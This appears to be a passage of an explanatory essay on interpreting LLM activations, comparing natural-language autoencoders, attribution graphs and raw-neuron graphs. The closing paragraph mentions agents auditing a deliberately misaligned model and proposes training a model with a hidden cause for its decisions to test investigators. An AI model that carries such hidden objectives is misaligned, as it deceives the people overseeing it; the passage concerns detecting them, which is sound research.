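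*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler alternative to attribution graphs. It trains one language model to describe a model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A researcher could read the description at "So I need to" in a minute and might learn that the model was treating $80 as a reduced price. But the description has no edges, so it wouldn't show where that idea came from or how strongly it contributed to "divide". The training also doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so step 5 would be just as necessary. It seems reasonable to read the description first and build a graph only if the source of the idea is still unclear.

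The outlook for fine detail could improve if transcoders turn out to be unnecessary. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable as they are, even in very large models. He disputes the standard view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, which is the main reason for using transcoders. A graph of real neurons would have no reconstruction errors, and researchers could build one for any open reasoning model without training anything first. But neurons are rarely exactly zero, so the graph would start with far more nodes and need more pruning.

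The 2025 review suggests settling the dispute by measuring how long researchers using different tools take to get from a strange behaviour to a correct explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the written descriptions did better than those without. Joined feature graphs haven't had a comparable test. One could train a model with a hidden cause for some of its decisions, give two groups of investigators the same traces and rollouts, and give only one group the graphs.
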